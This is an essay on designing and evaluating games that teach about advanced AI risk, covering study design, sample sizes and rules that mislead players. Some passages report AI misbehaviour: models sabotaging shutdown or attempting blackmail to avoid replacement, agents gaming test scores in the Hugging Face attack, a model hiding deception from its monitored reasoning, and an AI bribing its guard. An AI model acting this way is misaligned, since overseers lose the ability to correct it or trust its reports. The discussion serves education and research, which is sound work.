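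These percentages appear to be differences in rank, like the 25% improvement from debriefing. However, Sitzmann (2010), a summary for a trainers' magazine, presents them as increases in test scores.

Wouters and colleagues also mention Sitzmann's finding that when players were taught only through the game, they learned less than the comparison group. A teacher who sends a class a link to Universal Paperclips without any other teaching shouldn't expect the average result, because that average includes games that were accompanied by lessons.

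Some estimates are much higher. *Simulation-Based Learning in Higher Education*, which combines 145 studies, gives an average effect of 0.85 standard deviations. But those simulations let students practise complex skills, whereas most organisers of AI games want players to gain understanding. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (Tripathi and Kapralos, 2026) still describes the evidence on whether skills carry over to life outside the game as inconsistent.

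Researchers also continue to publish studies that can't show whether a game teaches better than other methods. In *AI-based Verbal and Visual Scaffolding in a Serious Game*, Wermann, Avila and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 152 people one of three versions of a game about quantum technology. All three groups improved by about the same amount, which the researchers took as confirmation that the game works. But because everyone played the game, a leaflet might have taught them just as much, and some of the improvement could have come from seeing the test twice. The study was designed to test whether an AI helper inside the game improved learning, and it found that the helper didn't.

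Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues (2026) evaluated a climate game called ClimarisQ with a questionnaire that people filled in only after playing. This method takes little effort and helps find out what confused players, but it can't show what changed because there are no earlier answers to compare.

### A role-play about the climate

The closest thing to a large test of a role-play about a global risk comes from World Climate, in which participants play delegates to United Nations climate talks. They negotiate emissions cuts and enter their pledges into a computer model that calculates how much the planet would warm. The first round of pledges usually falls well short of what is needed, so they negotiate again.

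In 2018, Juliette Rooney-Varga and colleagues published survey results from more than 2,000 participants in 39 sessions in eight countries. After the sessions, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and more hope, and were more eager to learn and do more about it. In the United States, participants who opposed government regulation of markets gained as much as the others.

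The study also found that participants were more likely to want to act if their sense of urgency had grown, but not if their knowledge had. An organiser who measured only the wish to act would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether participants understood the climate any better.

The World Climate study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the role-play worked better than a talk of the same length. Learning about climate is also easier to test than learning about AI risk. Climate scientists largely agree on how emissions cause warming, so researchers can mark survey answers right or wrong. Nobody has a comparable model of how an advanced AI will behave. A fair test about AI risk therefore has to cover what follows from stated assumptions, and leave people free to reject those assumptions.

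### What researchers have measured about AI risk

No controlled study of a game about advanced AI risk appears to have been published. No public evidence shows that players of any of the games or role-plays described so far understood the subject better than people who had read about it.

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tested short texts instead. In a pilot study to find out which arguments work, 100 people in the United States each read one of four explanations of catastrophic AI risk, taking about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who said they were much more concerned, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

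Wilson says this confirms that public opinion on AI risk is easy to influence, but the study is too weak to support that conclusion. He questioned participants only after they had read the text, and asked only how much they thought it had changed their minds. No comparison group read an unrelated text. Twenty of the 100 participants were his friends and relatives.

The four texts raised concern by different amounts, though the differences could be due to chance. A story about people gradually losing control of AI raised it the most, by an average of 1.88 points on Wilson's scale. An explanation of why AI systems take goals literally and seek resources raised it the least, by 1.24 points. That text says a machine would resist being switched off to achieve its goal, not because it wants to live, which is almost exactly the lesson of the paper game. Wilson didn't ask readers whether they had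 understood this. If a larger study found the same pattern, an organiser who chose material by how much concern it raised would reject the text that explains why AI systems behave this way.

Wilson suspects that people are sceptical about AI risk because they don't understand it. His study could have tested this with two or three extra questions.

The team behind Intelligence Rising has collected more relevant data. According to CSER, the team surveys participants before and after the game, observes them during play, and asks facilitators for their assessments. CSER says papers based on this work will appear shortly. A 2024 preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues referred to a forthcoming evaluation by Mani and colleagues, and the version published in 2025 still described the participant evaluations as forthcoming. As of October 2026, these evaluations don't seem to have appeared.

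Readers should check which outcome the player surveys measured. CSER says the game aims to make very powerful AI and its risks feel more plausible, and to teach lessons from research on AI governance. A survey can show that players find the risks more plausible without showing that they learned anything about them. The players may also have had little left to learn, because in at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of them already worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

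*"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) covers a related subject and offers a method worth copying. It describes a party game about how image generators behave, which 30 adults played in groups of three. The researchers asked them about the generators before and after the game, and marked each answer as accurate (1), showing no clear understanding (0) or flawed (−1). On that scale, Maya's answer about a computer's fear of dying would lower her score from 0 to −1 if she had started with no opinion, whereas an ordinary test would give her zero both times.

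The other study, *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), is about facial recognition and doesn't involve a game, but it has a comparison group. Participants wrote an email to regulators, explored either an interactive display of the technology's uses or an ordinary dashboard, and then wrote a second email. Writing an email requires participants to produce their own reasons, so a marker can judge how good those reasons are.

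### Designing a fair comparison

Nobody has carried out the test planned below. It would measure whether people who play and then discuss the ten-turn paper game understand its lesson better than people who read and then discuss an explanation.

People sign up for "a session about AI" without knowing whether they will get the game, and the organiser assigns them at random. If they could choose, keen players would choose the game, and the comparison would partly reflect differences between the people in each group. Both groups take a short test, spend the same amount of time on the lesson and its discussion, and take another test at the end.

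The readers, who read a text instead of playing, also need a discussion because debriefing has a large effect of its own. If only the players had one, they might do better just because they had talked about the topic. The organiser should make the text as good as possible, ideally by having it written by somebody who would like it to outperform the game. An explanation of the off switch takes about five minutes to read. Padding it to match a 20-minute game would make it worse, so the readers should spend the remaining time on worked examples.

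The organiser can measure enjoyment and concern too, but should decide beforehand that understanding is the main outcome. Otherwise they may be tempted to emphasise whichever of the three went up.

A test needs more people to detect a smaller effect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Meeting that standard takes about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people in each group, where d is the effect in standard deviations. The average effect in the research on serious games was about 0.3, which would require about 175 people in each group. An effect of 0.2 would require about 390.

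This calculation assumes that everyone learns separately, but people who play together don't. If one player explains the trick with the off switch to the whole table, everyone's score rises, so twelve people who played together provide less information than twelve who didn't. The intraclass correlation measures this effect as the share of the total variation in scores that is between tables rather than between people at the same table. For tables of 12 and a correlation of 0.05, the organiser multiplies the number of people by 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.55, and needs about 270 players. The same adjustment applies to the readers if they hold their discussions in groups of 12.

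| Intraclass correlation | People who play | Tables of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 271 | 23 |
| 0.10 | 368 | 31 |
| 0.20 | 560 | 47 |

The value of 0.05 is a guess, and it may be too low for a role-play in which the facilitator's rulings affect what everyone at the table sees. The organiser should also use several facilitators for each side, because if one brilliant teacher runs all the games, the results will mostly reflect that teacher's skill.

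These numbers are large but achievable. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising in four years, usually with 8 to 12 players, so they had at least 340 players if most games were that size. That would have been enough for the playing group in such a comparison, if the players had been new to the subject and the team had also recruited readers.

A follow-up a month later would show whether the lesson lasts. Wouters and colleagues found that few studies include one, although games did slightly better on delayed tests (an effect size of 0.36) than on immediate ones. Some people won't reply, and those who do may be the ones who liked the session. If a fifth are likely to drop out, the organiser should start with about 340 people in each group, pay them to take the second test, and check whether those who dropped out had scored differently on the first.

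Finding no difference would also be useful, since a text costs much less than 23 sessions with a facilitator. But it wouldn't show whether a text or a game works better for people at home, because the readers in an experiment have agreed to read. Suppose 100 people receive a link to an article, 20 read it and ten of them understand it, while another 100 receive a link to a game, 45 finish it and 15 understand it. The game teaches more people, even though a larger share of the article's readers understand it. A designer who makes this argument for a game should count everyone who received the link, including those who closed it after a minute.

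### Three sample questions

All three questions are about machines that don't appear in the game, the text or either discussion.

1. *A machine in a post office earns a point for every letter it sorts this year. In March, an engineer comes to unplug it for good. Does it have a reason to stop her, and if so, what is it?* It does, because it can't sort letters while it is off. Fear of dying is again the wrong reason, but "No, machines don't want anything" is wrong too, because the points give it a reason whatever it feels.
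2. *A greenhouse controller earns a point for every hour that the temperature stays at 20 degrees, until midnight on Friday. The gardener plans to unplug it on Saturday. Would stopping him earn it any more points?* The answer is no, because it can't earn any points after Friday. A player who says yes has probably concluded that every machine resists being switched off.
3. *A shop has two robots. One has finished its only task and plays a recording that says "Please don't turn me off, I'm scared." The other never speaks. It is halfway through counting the stock and earns a point for each item. Which has more reason to keep people away from its switch?* The silent one does. Anyone who picks the frightened one is judging the machine by its apparent feelings.

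Maya would probably get all three questions wrong, and Tom would probably get them right. Someone who thinks the whole subject is nonsense could also get them right, because each question states what the machine earns points for and doesn't ask whether anybody would build it. If only believers could pass, the test would measure agreement instead of learning.

Participants have to explain their answer to the first question but only choose an answer to the others. Using both kinds of question is useful because, as Wouters and colleagues point out, players sometimes learn to apply a rule that they can't put into words. But people can guess the second and third answers correctly half the time, so a proper study would need 10 or 12 questions. Researchers would divide these into two sets of similar difficulty and give half the participants one set first and half the other, so that nobody sees the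 same question twice. Whoever marks the written answers shouldn't know whether they came from a player or a reader, or from before or after the session.

A teacher with one class of 30 can't do any of this reliably. With 15 players and 15 readers, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 is only about one in eight, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that there is none. But the teacher can still ask the three questions and read the answers. If 20 pupils write that the post office machine is afraid of dying, the teacher can tell without a comparison group that the session didn't teach them the lesson.

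## Checking what a game gets wrong about advanced AI

A player can correctly answer every question about the post office, the greenhouse and the shop and still leave with a false belief that the designer never meant to teach. For instance, someone who has finished the Civilization mod has spent hours planning around a shared counter that measures how close the world is to disaster. The player is never told that such a counter exists in reality, but couldn't have won without acting as if it did.

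### Learning the model in order to win

In *Three Play Effects* (2007), the digital media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin called this kind of learning the "SimCity effect", in which play leads people to an accurate understanding of how software works inside. SimCity players build a road or a police station, see what happens to the neighbourhood, and gradually work out the software's rules. Those rules may be wrong about real cities.

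Grand Text Auto's *EP 8.2* (2008), a draft chapter that Wardrip-Fruin posted for comment, traces some of SimCity's ideas to Jay Forrester of MIT. Forrester's simulations led him to conclude that building cheap housing makes a city poorer. Critics replied that he had assumed housing attracts people more strongly than jobs do, and that his simulated city had a fixed size and no commuters.

The chapter also repeats a story by Paul Starr, a Princeton sociologist. While playing SimCity with his eleven-year-old daughter, he complained that the program was biased against mixed-use development. "It's just the way the game works," she told him. A few months earlier, at the White House, someone had told him almost the same thing about the computer model that would probably determine how Congress estimated the cost of health care reform.

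Critics of SimCity take such stories as a warning, because nobody can play well without acting on the model. Wardrip-Fruin is more hopeful, because the girl knew she was dealing with a rule, and people who see only a model's conclusions often don't realize that. But a reader of his draft objected that Forrester had published his assumptions in a 300-page book, while SimCity's are never stated. Wardrip-Fruin agreed that having a feel for a model is different from being able to describe it.

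Players of a game about AI get a feel for the rules they need to win, but they may be unable to list them, and they have no reason to notice what the designer left out. Anderson and colleagues suggest that players may apply SimCity's rules to real cities, and cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one instead. A player asked whether a government should allow a new AI laboratory may answer by thinking about how the laboratory would change the game's counter.

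Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a related warning about films and novels in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned The Terminator, The Matrix or Asimov's robots more than half the time. They didn't believe these stories, but they reasoned as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen again here.

Yudkowsky, too, caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a connection and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character's abilities. His warning applies equally to games he likes. A player who says that a real AI would cure cancer before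 turning on people, because the machine in Universal Paperclips did, is treating a decision by the game's designer, Frank Lantz, as evidence about real AI.

One of his complaints about stories is that they show only one future, because a novelist can't write that the hero is carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. Some games avoid this. A class that pools twenty runs of the ten-turn off-switch game, for example, sees a range of results. But pooling the runs may make the fiction more persuasive, because an average of 65 clips looks like a measurement even though the designer chose the 10% chance of shutdown behind it.

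### A check in four steps

An organiser can look for these errors before a session with a sheet of paper and somebody who has just played the game.

1. List the rules, starting with the ones that decide who wins.
2. Beside each rule, write the belief about real AI that a player could take from it. The designer is a poor judge of this, so ask the person who has just played what advice they would now give a real company or government.
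3. Compare each belief with current evidence. Note whether it makes AI look too dangerous, too safe, or dangerous for the wrong reason.
4. If the lesson would survive a change to the rule, change it. Otherwise keep the rule and correct the belief in the debrief.

In the off-switch game, for example, the machine can disable its switch no matter what people have told it. In the suggested debrief, "Tell it not to" counts as a poor answer to the question of how to stop the machine from doing this. A player could reasonably conclude that instructions make no difference to an AI.

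In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 model some maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged only seven. In the group's later tests, some models interfered even when explicitly told not to.

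So the player's belief is too strong, though the 79 runs offer the designer some support. The experiment doesn't show why o3 interfered. It may have done so because its training rewarded finishing problems, which would make it a little like the paper machine. The teacher should keep the rule, because the lesson needs a machine whose only goal is clips. In the debrief, the teacher can explain that current language models have also learned to follow instructions, though not reliably.

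The table below applies the check to rules that appear in many games about advanced AI.

| Rule in the game | Belief a player may take away | Comparison with current evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer types in the AI's only goal | Better wording would remove the danger | Current systems get many of their tendencies from training | Add a short exercise in which training produces the goal |
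| A person plays the AI as they like | A dangerous AI is angry or ambitious | A task or a score can lead to harm without either | Give the player a written goal and ask how each move serves it |
| The AI can win only by taking over | Every capable AI will try to take over | Current systems finish most tasks without trying, which says little about stronger ones | Let the AI win by finishing a limited task or making a deal |
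| One AI acts and nobody resists | People and other AIs are helpless | Defenders have stopped AI agents, but agents have also worked together | Add a defender and a second AI |
| A counter shows how near disaster is | There will be a clear warning | Nobody knows where such a limit lies | Hide the exact limit |
| Players can start again | Any mistake can be put right | This has held so far, but people dispute whether it always will | Change the hidden numbers and count only one game |
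| The AI sits at the table as a rival | People will know who the enemy is | Harm could come from a system that people rely on | Mix the AI's advice with advice from people |
| An ordinary person plays a superhuman AI | People could outwit it | Nobody can show how such a mind would play | Give the player stated advantages and call them guesses |

### Goals that nobody typed in

Most paperclip games express the machine's goal as a sentence or a button. Companies make today's chatbots and agents by training a language model on an enormous amount of text, then adjusting it by rewarding some responses over others. They also give the model written instructions, but training leaves it with tendencies that no engineer wrote down.

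Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 how surprising these tendencies can be. They gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes answered questions unrelated to code in alarming ways, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. On a small set of selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were alarming. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a security class. Nobody had given the model a goal of harming people, so wording its goal more carefully would not have prevented the problem.

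People also disagree about whether the paperclip example was meant to be about a goal that someone typed in. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* calls that interpretation outer alignment failure. Yudkowsky's own interpretation is the inner alignment failure mentioned earlier, in which the AI ends up with a goal that nobody chose. The page's new title comes from his interpretation, because such an AI's goal might be to make tiny molecular squiggles that only happen to be shaped like paperclips.

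Bostrom's 2003 paper fits the first interpretation, because the programmers in it make a mistake in designing the goal. Yudkowsky did not say publicly until 2022 that he had intended the second. In the edit history on the Alignment Forum, an earlier version stated as fact that inner alignment was the intended lesson, and a later one attributes the claim to Yudkowsky. The credit for the idea also changed, from Bostrom to conversations between the two men, and then to a mailing list post by Yudkowsky. A commenter in *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* asked why Yudkowsky had let almost everyone misunderstand such a popular example for so long.

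These pages don't establish what Yudkowsky had in mind, but they do show that a teacher who presents the machine as badly instructed is following a published version of the example. The distinction still matters in class because the two failures need different remedies. Students who know only about bad instructions will suggest writing a better goal, which doesn't fix a goal that training produced by accident.

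A class can see the second kind of failure in three minutes with a red cup and a blue cup, though nobody has tested this exercise. The teacher puts the red cup on the left with a paperclip under it. A player chooses a cup, and the teacher says only "right" or "wrong". They repeat this eight times without moving the cups, and the player soon gets it right every time. Then the teacher swaps the cups, keeping the paperclip under the red one. Some players will choose the red cup, and others will choose the left cup, which is now blue. Either habit would have earned the same score during training, and the teacher never told the player to follow either one.

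Software can make the same mistake. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program that had learned to play a platform game in which a coin was always at the far right of each level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't quite match either interpretation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, which tests AI systems, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that OpenAI's agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how their test calculated scores. This resembles a narrow goal, because the agents pursued a better score even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. But unlike identical paperclip maximisers, the agents differed from one another. According to the LessWrong version of the report,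 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one agent decided that what another was doing was malicious and refused to take part.

The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to ask whether particular training runs reinforced it. Until someone answers that question, a teacher can use the incident as an example of agents pursuing a score, but not as proof that training gave them a fixed goal.

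### Human motives in the machine's role

People attributed minds to computers long before chatbots became common. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, a program that imitated a therapist by turning parts of the user's last sentence into a question. Wardrip-Fruin writes that some users assumed it was very complex inside, a mistake that computer scientists named the Eliza effect. He adds that the illusion soon fails if people keep playing with the program, because they notice how simple it is.

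When a person plays the AI in a role-play, continued play doesn't correct the mistake, because the AI's motives really are human. The player may be bored, want revenge for an earlier betrayal, or just want to win. The other players see an ambitious AI and may not realise that the ambition came from the person playing it.

The facilitator can give the AI player a card with a written goal, such as the research goal suggested for the AI 2027 exercise. For each action, the player writes one line explaining how it serves the goal. The player could justify taking control of the power station because the laboratories need electricity, but probably couldn't justify humiliating the president. If the player can't think of a reason, the facilitator disallows the action. Reading these lines aloud at the end shows the group which actions came from the goal.

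A machine can do harm without hating anyone, and hostile words aren't good evidence of what it feels. Telling a class this is more accurate than saying that computers can't be malicious, which is how teachers often correct the idea of an evil machine. That claim was safer when Universal Paperclips came out. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about evil robots, and Betley's retrained model sometimes sounded like one, though this doesn't show whether it felt anything like hatred.

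### Takeover as the only way to win

A player of Universal Paperclips who never releases the HypnoDrones can keep selling paperclips but won't see the rest of the game, so nearly everyone goes through with the takeover out of curiosity. A role-play also pushes players toward a takeover if the AI player's card lists "gain control of the world" as the only way to win. Players may conclude that any sufficiently capable AI will take over, when the designer left no other way to advance or win.

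Most of the many tasks people now give AI systems end with something like a summary, a piece of code or a wrong answer. This is weak evidence about much more capable systems, because an AI planning a treacherous turn, in which it turns against people once it is powerful enough, would also behave well while it was weak. But a game should at least show players that an AI can finish a task and stop. Otherwise they won't ask why it didn't stop in other cases.

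A designer can add ways to win other than takeover without making the AI harmless. Suppose an AI player scores for completed research, and a government offers it more computing time if it accepts inspections. The AI can accept or try to seize the computers. Its better move depends on the terms of the deal and the balance of power. If the offer is generous and seizure is risky, it should accept. The group can then discuss what would happen if the AI became strong enough to seize the computers with little risk.

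### One AI, with nobody to stop it

In Universal Paperclips, no army, regulator or security engineer interferes with the AI once its drones are out. That keeps the game short, and it is accurate if the AI is far more capable than everyone else combined. But it is much too pessimistic about present systems. Hugging Face, for example, cut OpenAI's agents off from its servers within days of the attack.

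The incident also involved hundreds of agents working together. A game with only one AI can overstate the risk, because a second AI might expose the first, or understate it, because the second might help the first.

The paper game can show both possibilities with two machines. The first follows the usual rules, and the second earns five clips whenever it reports an attempt to disable the first machine's switch. If the second machine catches more than about 28% of attempts, the first does better by leaving its switch alone, just as it would with a human inspector. But if the first machine may offer the second ten clips not to report an attempt, a second machine whose only goal is to get clips will accept. Students who suggested using one AI to guard another can then work out what goals the guard would need for that to be safe.

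In a larger role-play, the defender needs limited powers to act. A security team that can inspect two systems per turn, or shut down one data centre, has to make choices. If the team can only announce that it is worried, players learn that defence is useless even though the game never tested it.

### Rules that make AI look too safe

Many games also make their dangers easier to survive than real ones might be, partly because players enjoy having a fair chance. Yudkowsky's essay quotes Bostrom making a similar point about films. Bostrom wrote that sudden human extinction may be much more probable than a heroic victory over an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

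The visible limit of 800 in the Civilization mod is an example. If players knew only that the limit lay between 600 and 1,000, with every value equally likely, stopping at 790 would carry a 47.5% chance of disaster, and even stopping at 640 would carry a 10% chance. Players would have to decide how much danger to accept, which they don't have to do when they can see the exact limit.

Real warnings can also be hard to interpret. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack a major warning shot and suggested that it might be the last (Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). Someone else could see the same events as a security failure that the companies have learned from. A facilitator can recreate this uncertainty by preparing three incidents: an ordinary software fault, a crime by a human using AI, and an early sign that an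 AI is escaping control. The facilitator describes all three in the same flat tone, and players have to decide which one deserves their limited attention.

Good behaviour in a test can also be misleading. In 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4, one of its own models, in a fictional company where it discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one version, the model first had to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, and said it had seen no such blackmail in real use. Even so, a game in which every dangerous AI fails its safety test would give players too much confidence in testing.

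Whether a game should let players start again is harder to judge. So far, people have been able to investigate AI failures and repair the damage, and sceptics reasonably expect this to continue. Those who fear catastrophe think one failure by a powerful enough system might leave nobody able to try again. A game that resets after every disaster can't represent their view, but players who get only one attempt may not understand why they lost.

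One compromise is to hold two practice games and then a final one. The facilitator draws a new hidden limit for each game, so a group that lost at 730 can't just stop at 720 in the next. Before the final game, the facilitator announces that there will be no replay, so players who have had time to learn the rules still have to make one decision they can't take back.

### An enemy at the table

In some role-plays, one player wears an "AI" badge, and the others watch that player from the start. Yudkowsky complained that The Matrix directs attention to a struggle between "us" and "them" and to who will win. A badge has much the same effect. Players may spend the session guarding against the AI's armies and overlook the possibility that they have come to depend on its advice.

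The facilitator can make the AI less conspicuous by having it advise every team. At the start of each turn, each team receives three unsigned notes, two from human experts and one from the AI, all of which may be useful. At the end, the facilitator reveals which notes the AI wrote and asks the players whether it steered them towards its own goals. If the AI only gave good advice, the facilitator should tell them so.

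However, making the AI undetectable would be a mistake. Current models often write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which investigators can read, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. But a model can learn to keep signs of deception out of its written reasoning, as one did when OpenAI penalised it for reasoning that revealed its deception. A fair version of the game could let a team pay to read the AI's private notes, which might leave out something important.

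Another problem is that the person playing the AI can't think of moves that only a far more intelligent mind would find. *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* (Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues, 2016), which Frank Lantz co-wrote the year before he released Universal Paperclips, assumes that a superintelligence would be to us as an adult is to a child, an expert to a novice or a human to an animal. The paper uses this comparison to imagine what games such a machine might choose to play with people, but doesn't test it. If the comparison is even roughly right, asking a visitor to stand in for a superintelligence is like asking a beginner to stand in for a chess grandmaster. The visitor may lose, and the audience may then underestimate what a superintelligence could do.

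Their list of friendly games between experts and novices includes handicapped Go, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. A facilitator can similarly give the AI player an advantage, so that an ordinary person can stand in for an expert. For example, the AI player might read one secret order each turn, take back one move per game, or have two people help with planning. The StarCraft proposal was instead to bring in a player who really was better than everyone else.

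Each advantage is also a guess about what a superintelligence could do. If the facilitator lets all of the AI's plans succeed because "it's superintelligent", players will learn that resistance is hopeless, but only because the facilitator decided it was. It is better to list the advantages on a card everyone can read, so that players can say in the debrief which ones they found unrealistic.

### The sceptics' case

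Better rules won't resolve every objection that sceptics of catastrophic AI risk have to these games. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI would seek power, so a game in which it always does teaches one side's conclusion as fact. Someone reading Bostrom can disagree with a paragraph and keep reading, but a player who acts on their disagreement with a rule will probably lose, and may take the loss as evidence that they were wrong.

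In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an AI that takes instructions too literally would fail at minor jobs before anyone let it run anything important. They give the example of a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it. On this view, a paperclip game leaves out the years of ordinary testing that would have prevented the disaster.

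Defenders reply that a toy model isolates one mechanism. A physics teacher can use a frictionless slope to explain acceleration without claiming that friction doesn't exist. They can also point out that the machine in Universal Paperclips does pass its early tests, because it understands what people want and behaves well while it needs them. Narayanan and Kapoor's robot fails because it lacks common sense, but the machine in the game has common sense.

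The sceptics can accept this and still object that the game has replaced a stupid machine with a deceptive one, and that there must also be evidence that the deceptive one exists. Anthropic's test shows that a model's behaviour can vary with whether it thinks it is being tested, but not that a model could hide a long-term plan through years of real work.

The defence is sound when a game teaches a conditional claim, such as "a machine that scores only while it is on has a reason to stay on". But the organiser has to tell players what the game assumes, because they have no experience of advanced AI to compare it with. Physics students know about friction from daily life and can see what their model leaves out. The defence fails if players conclude that "AI will resist us", because a model of one mechanism can't show how often that mechanism will operate in reality.

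Some games offer more than one mechanism and also promote a policy. Anderson, Karzmark and Wardrip-Fruin (2020) note that SimCity supports a particular model of urban planning by letting only certain kinds of city thrive. The Choice Before Us supports tool AI in a similar way. Its designer, Nick, says it is not a simulation, but he also wrote that reality is more unforgiving than fiction and that he wanted the game to feel that way. Players will learn this opinion about AI from how hard the game is to win.

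A campaign group may use a game to persuade people, but it should tell them so. Schools have a stricter duty. In England, for example, the law requires them to present opposing views on political issues in a balanced way, and these issues would probably include whether governments should stop companies from building more powerful AI. A teacher can explain why a machine might resist shutdown without taking a side on that question. If the game rewards a particular policy, the class also needs to hear the arguments against that policy.

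A simple way to start is to give players the list of rules from the four-step check and ask each of them to cross out the one they believe least. If someone crosses out "nobody notices when the machine disables its switch", the group works out what would happen if somebody did notice. Sceptics can contribute without pretending to accept the game's conclusion, and players who fear advanced AI have to say which assumptions their fear depends on.

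### Letting the danger fail to arise

A fair game would sometimes include a safe AI, and being careful would have drawbacks. If caution has no drawbacks, players won't learn why a reasonable person might go ahead.

Suppose a company has a new system that could speed up medical research. If the company releases it, it gains 10 points if the system is safe and loses points if it is dangerous. The players choose the size of that loss beforehand, based on how bad they think the result would be. The company can first spend 2 points on a test that always shows whether the system is safe, and then release it only if it is.

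If the chance of danger is p and the loss is L, releasing at once is worth 10(1 − p) − pL points on average. Testing first is worth 10(1 − p) − 2, so it is better when p is greater than 2/L. A player who sets the loss at 100 points should test if the chance of danger is above 2%, while one who sets it at 10 should test only above 20%. If the test misses half of all dangerous systems, both thresholds double, to 4% and 40%.

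Two reasonable players can now make opposite choices and identify what they disagree about, which may be the chance of danger, the size of the loss or how well the test works. Playing the game doesn't show who is right, and outside evidence might change any of the three numbers.

In a longer role-play, the players can set the odds themselves. Before the session, everyone privately writes down the chance that the AI will be dangerous, and the facilitator uses the average to make a deck of ten cards. If the average is 20%, two cards give the AI a dangerous goal and eight give it a harmless one. The facilitator draws a card and shows it only to the AI player.

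With four tables, each drawing from its own deck, there is about a 41% chance that every group will get a harmless AI. The facilitator needs a debrief ready for that result. Some groups will have delayed useful medicines because they feared the AI, while others will have released it without checking and seen no harm. The facilitator can ask both whether they would make the same choice again without knowing which card they had drawn.
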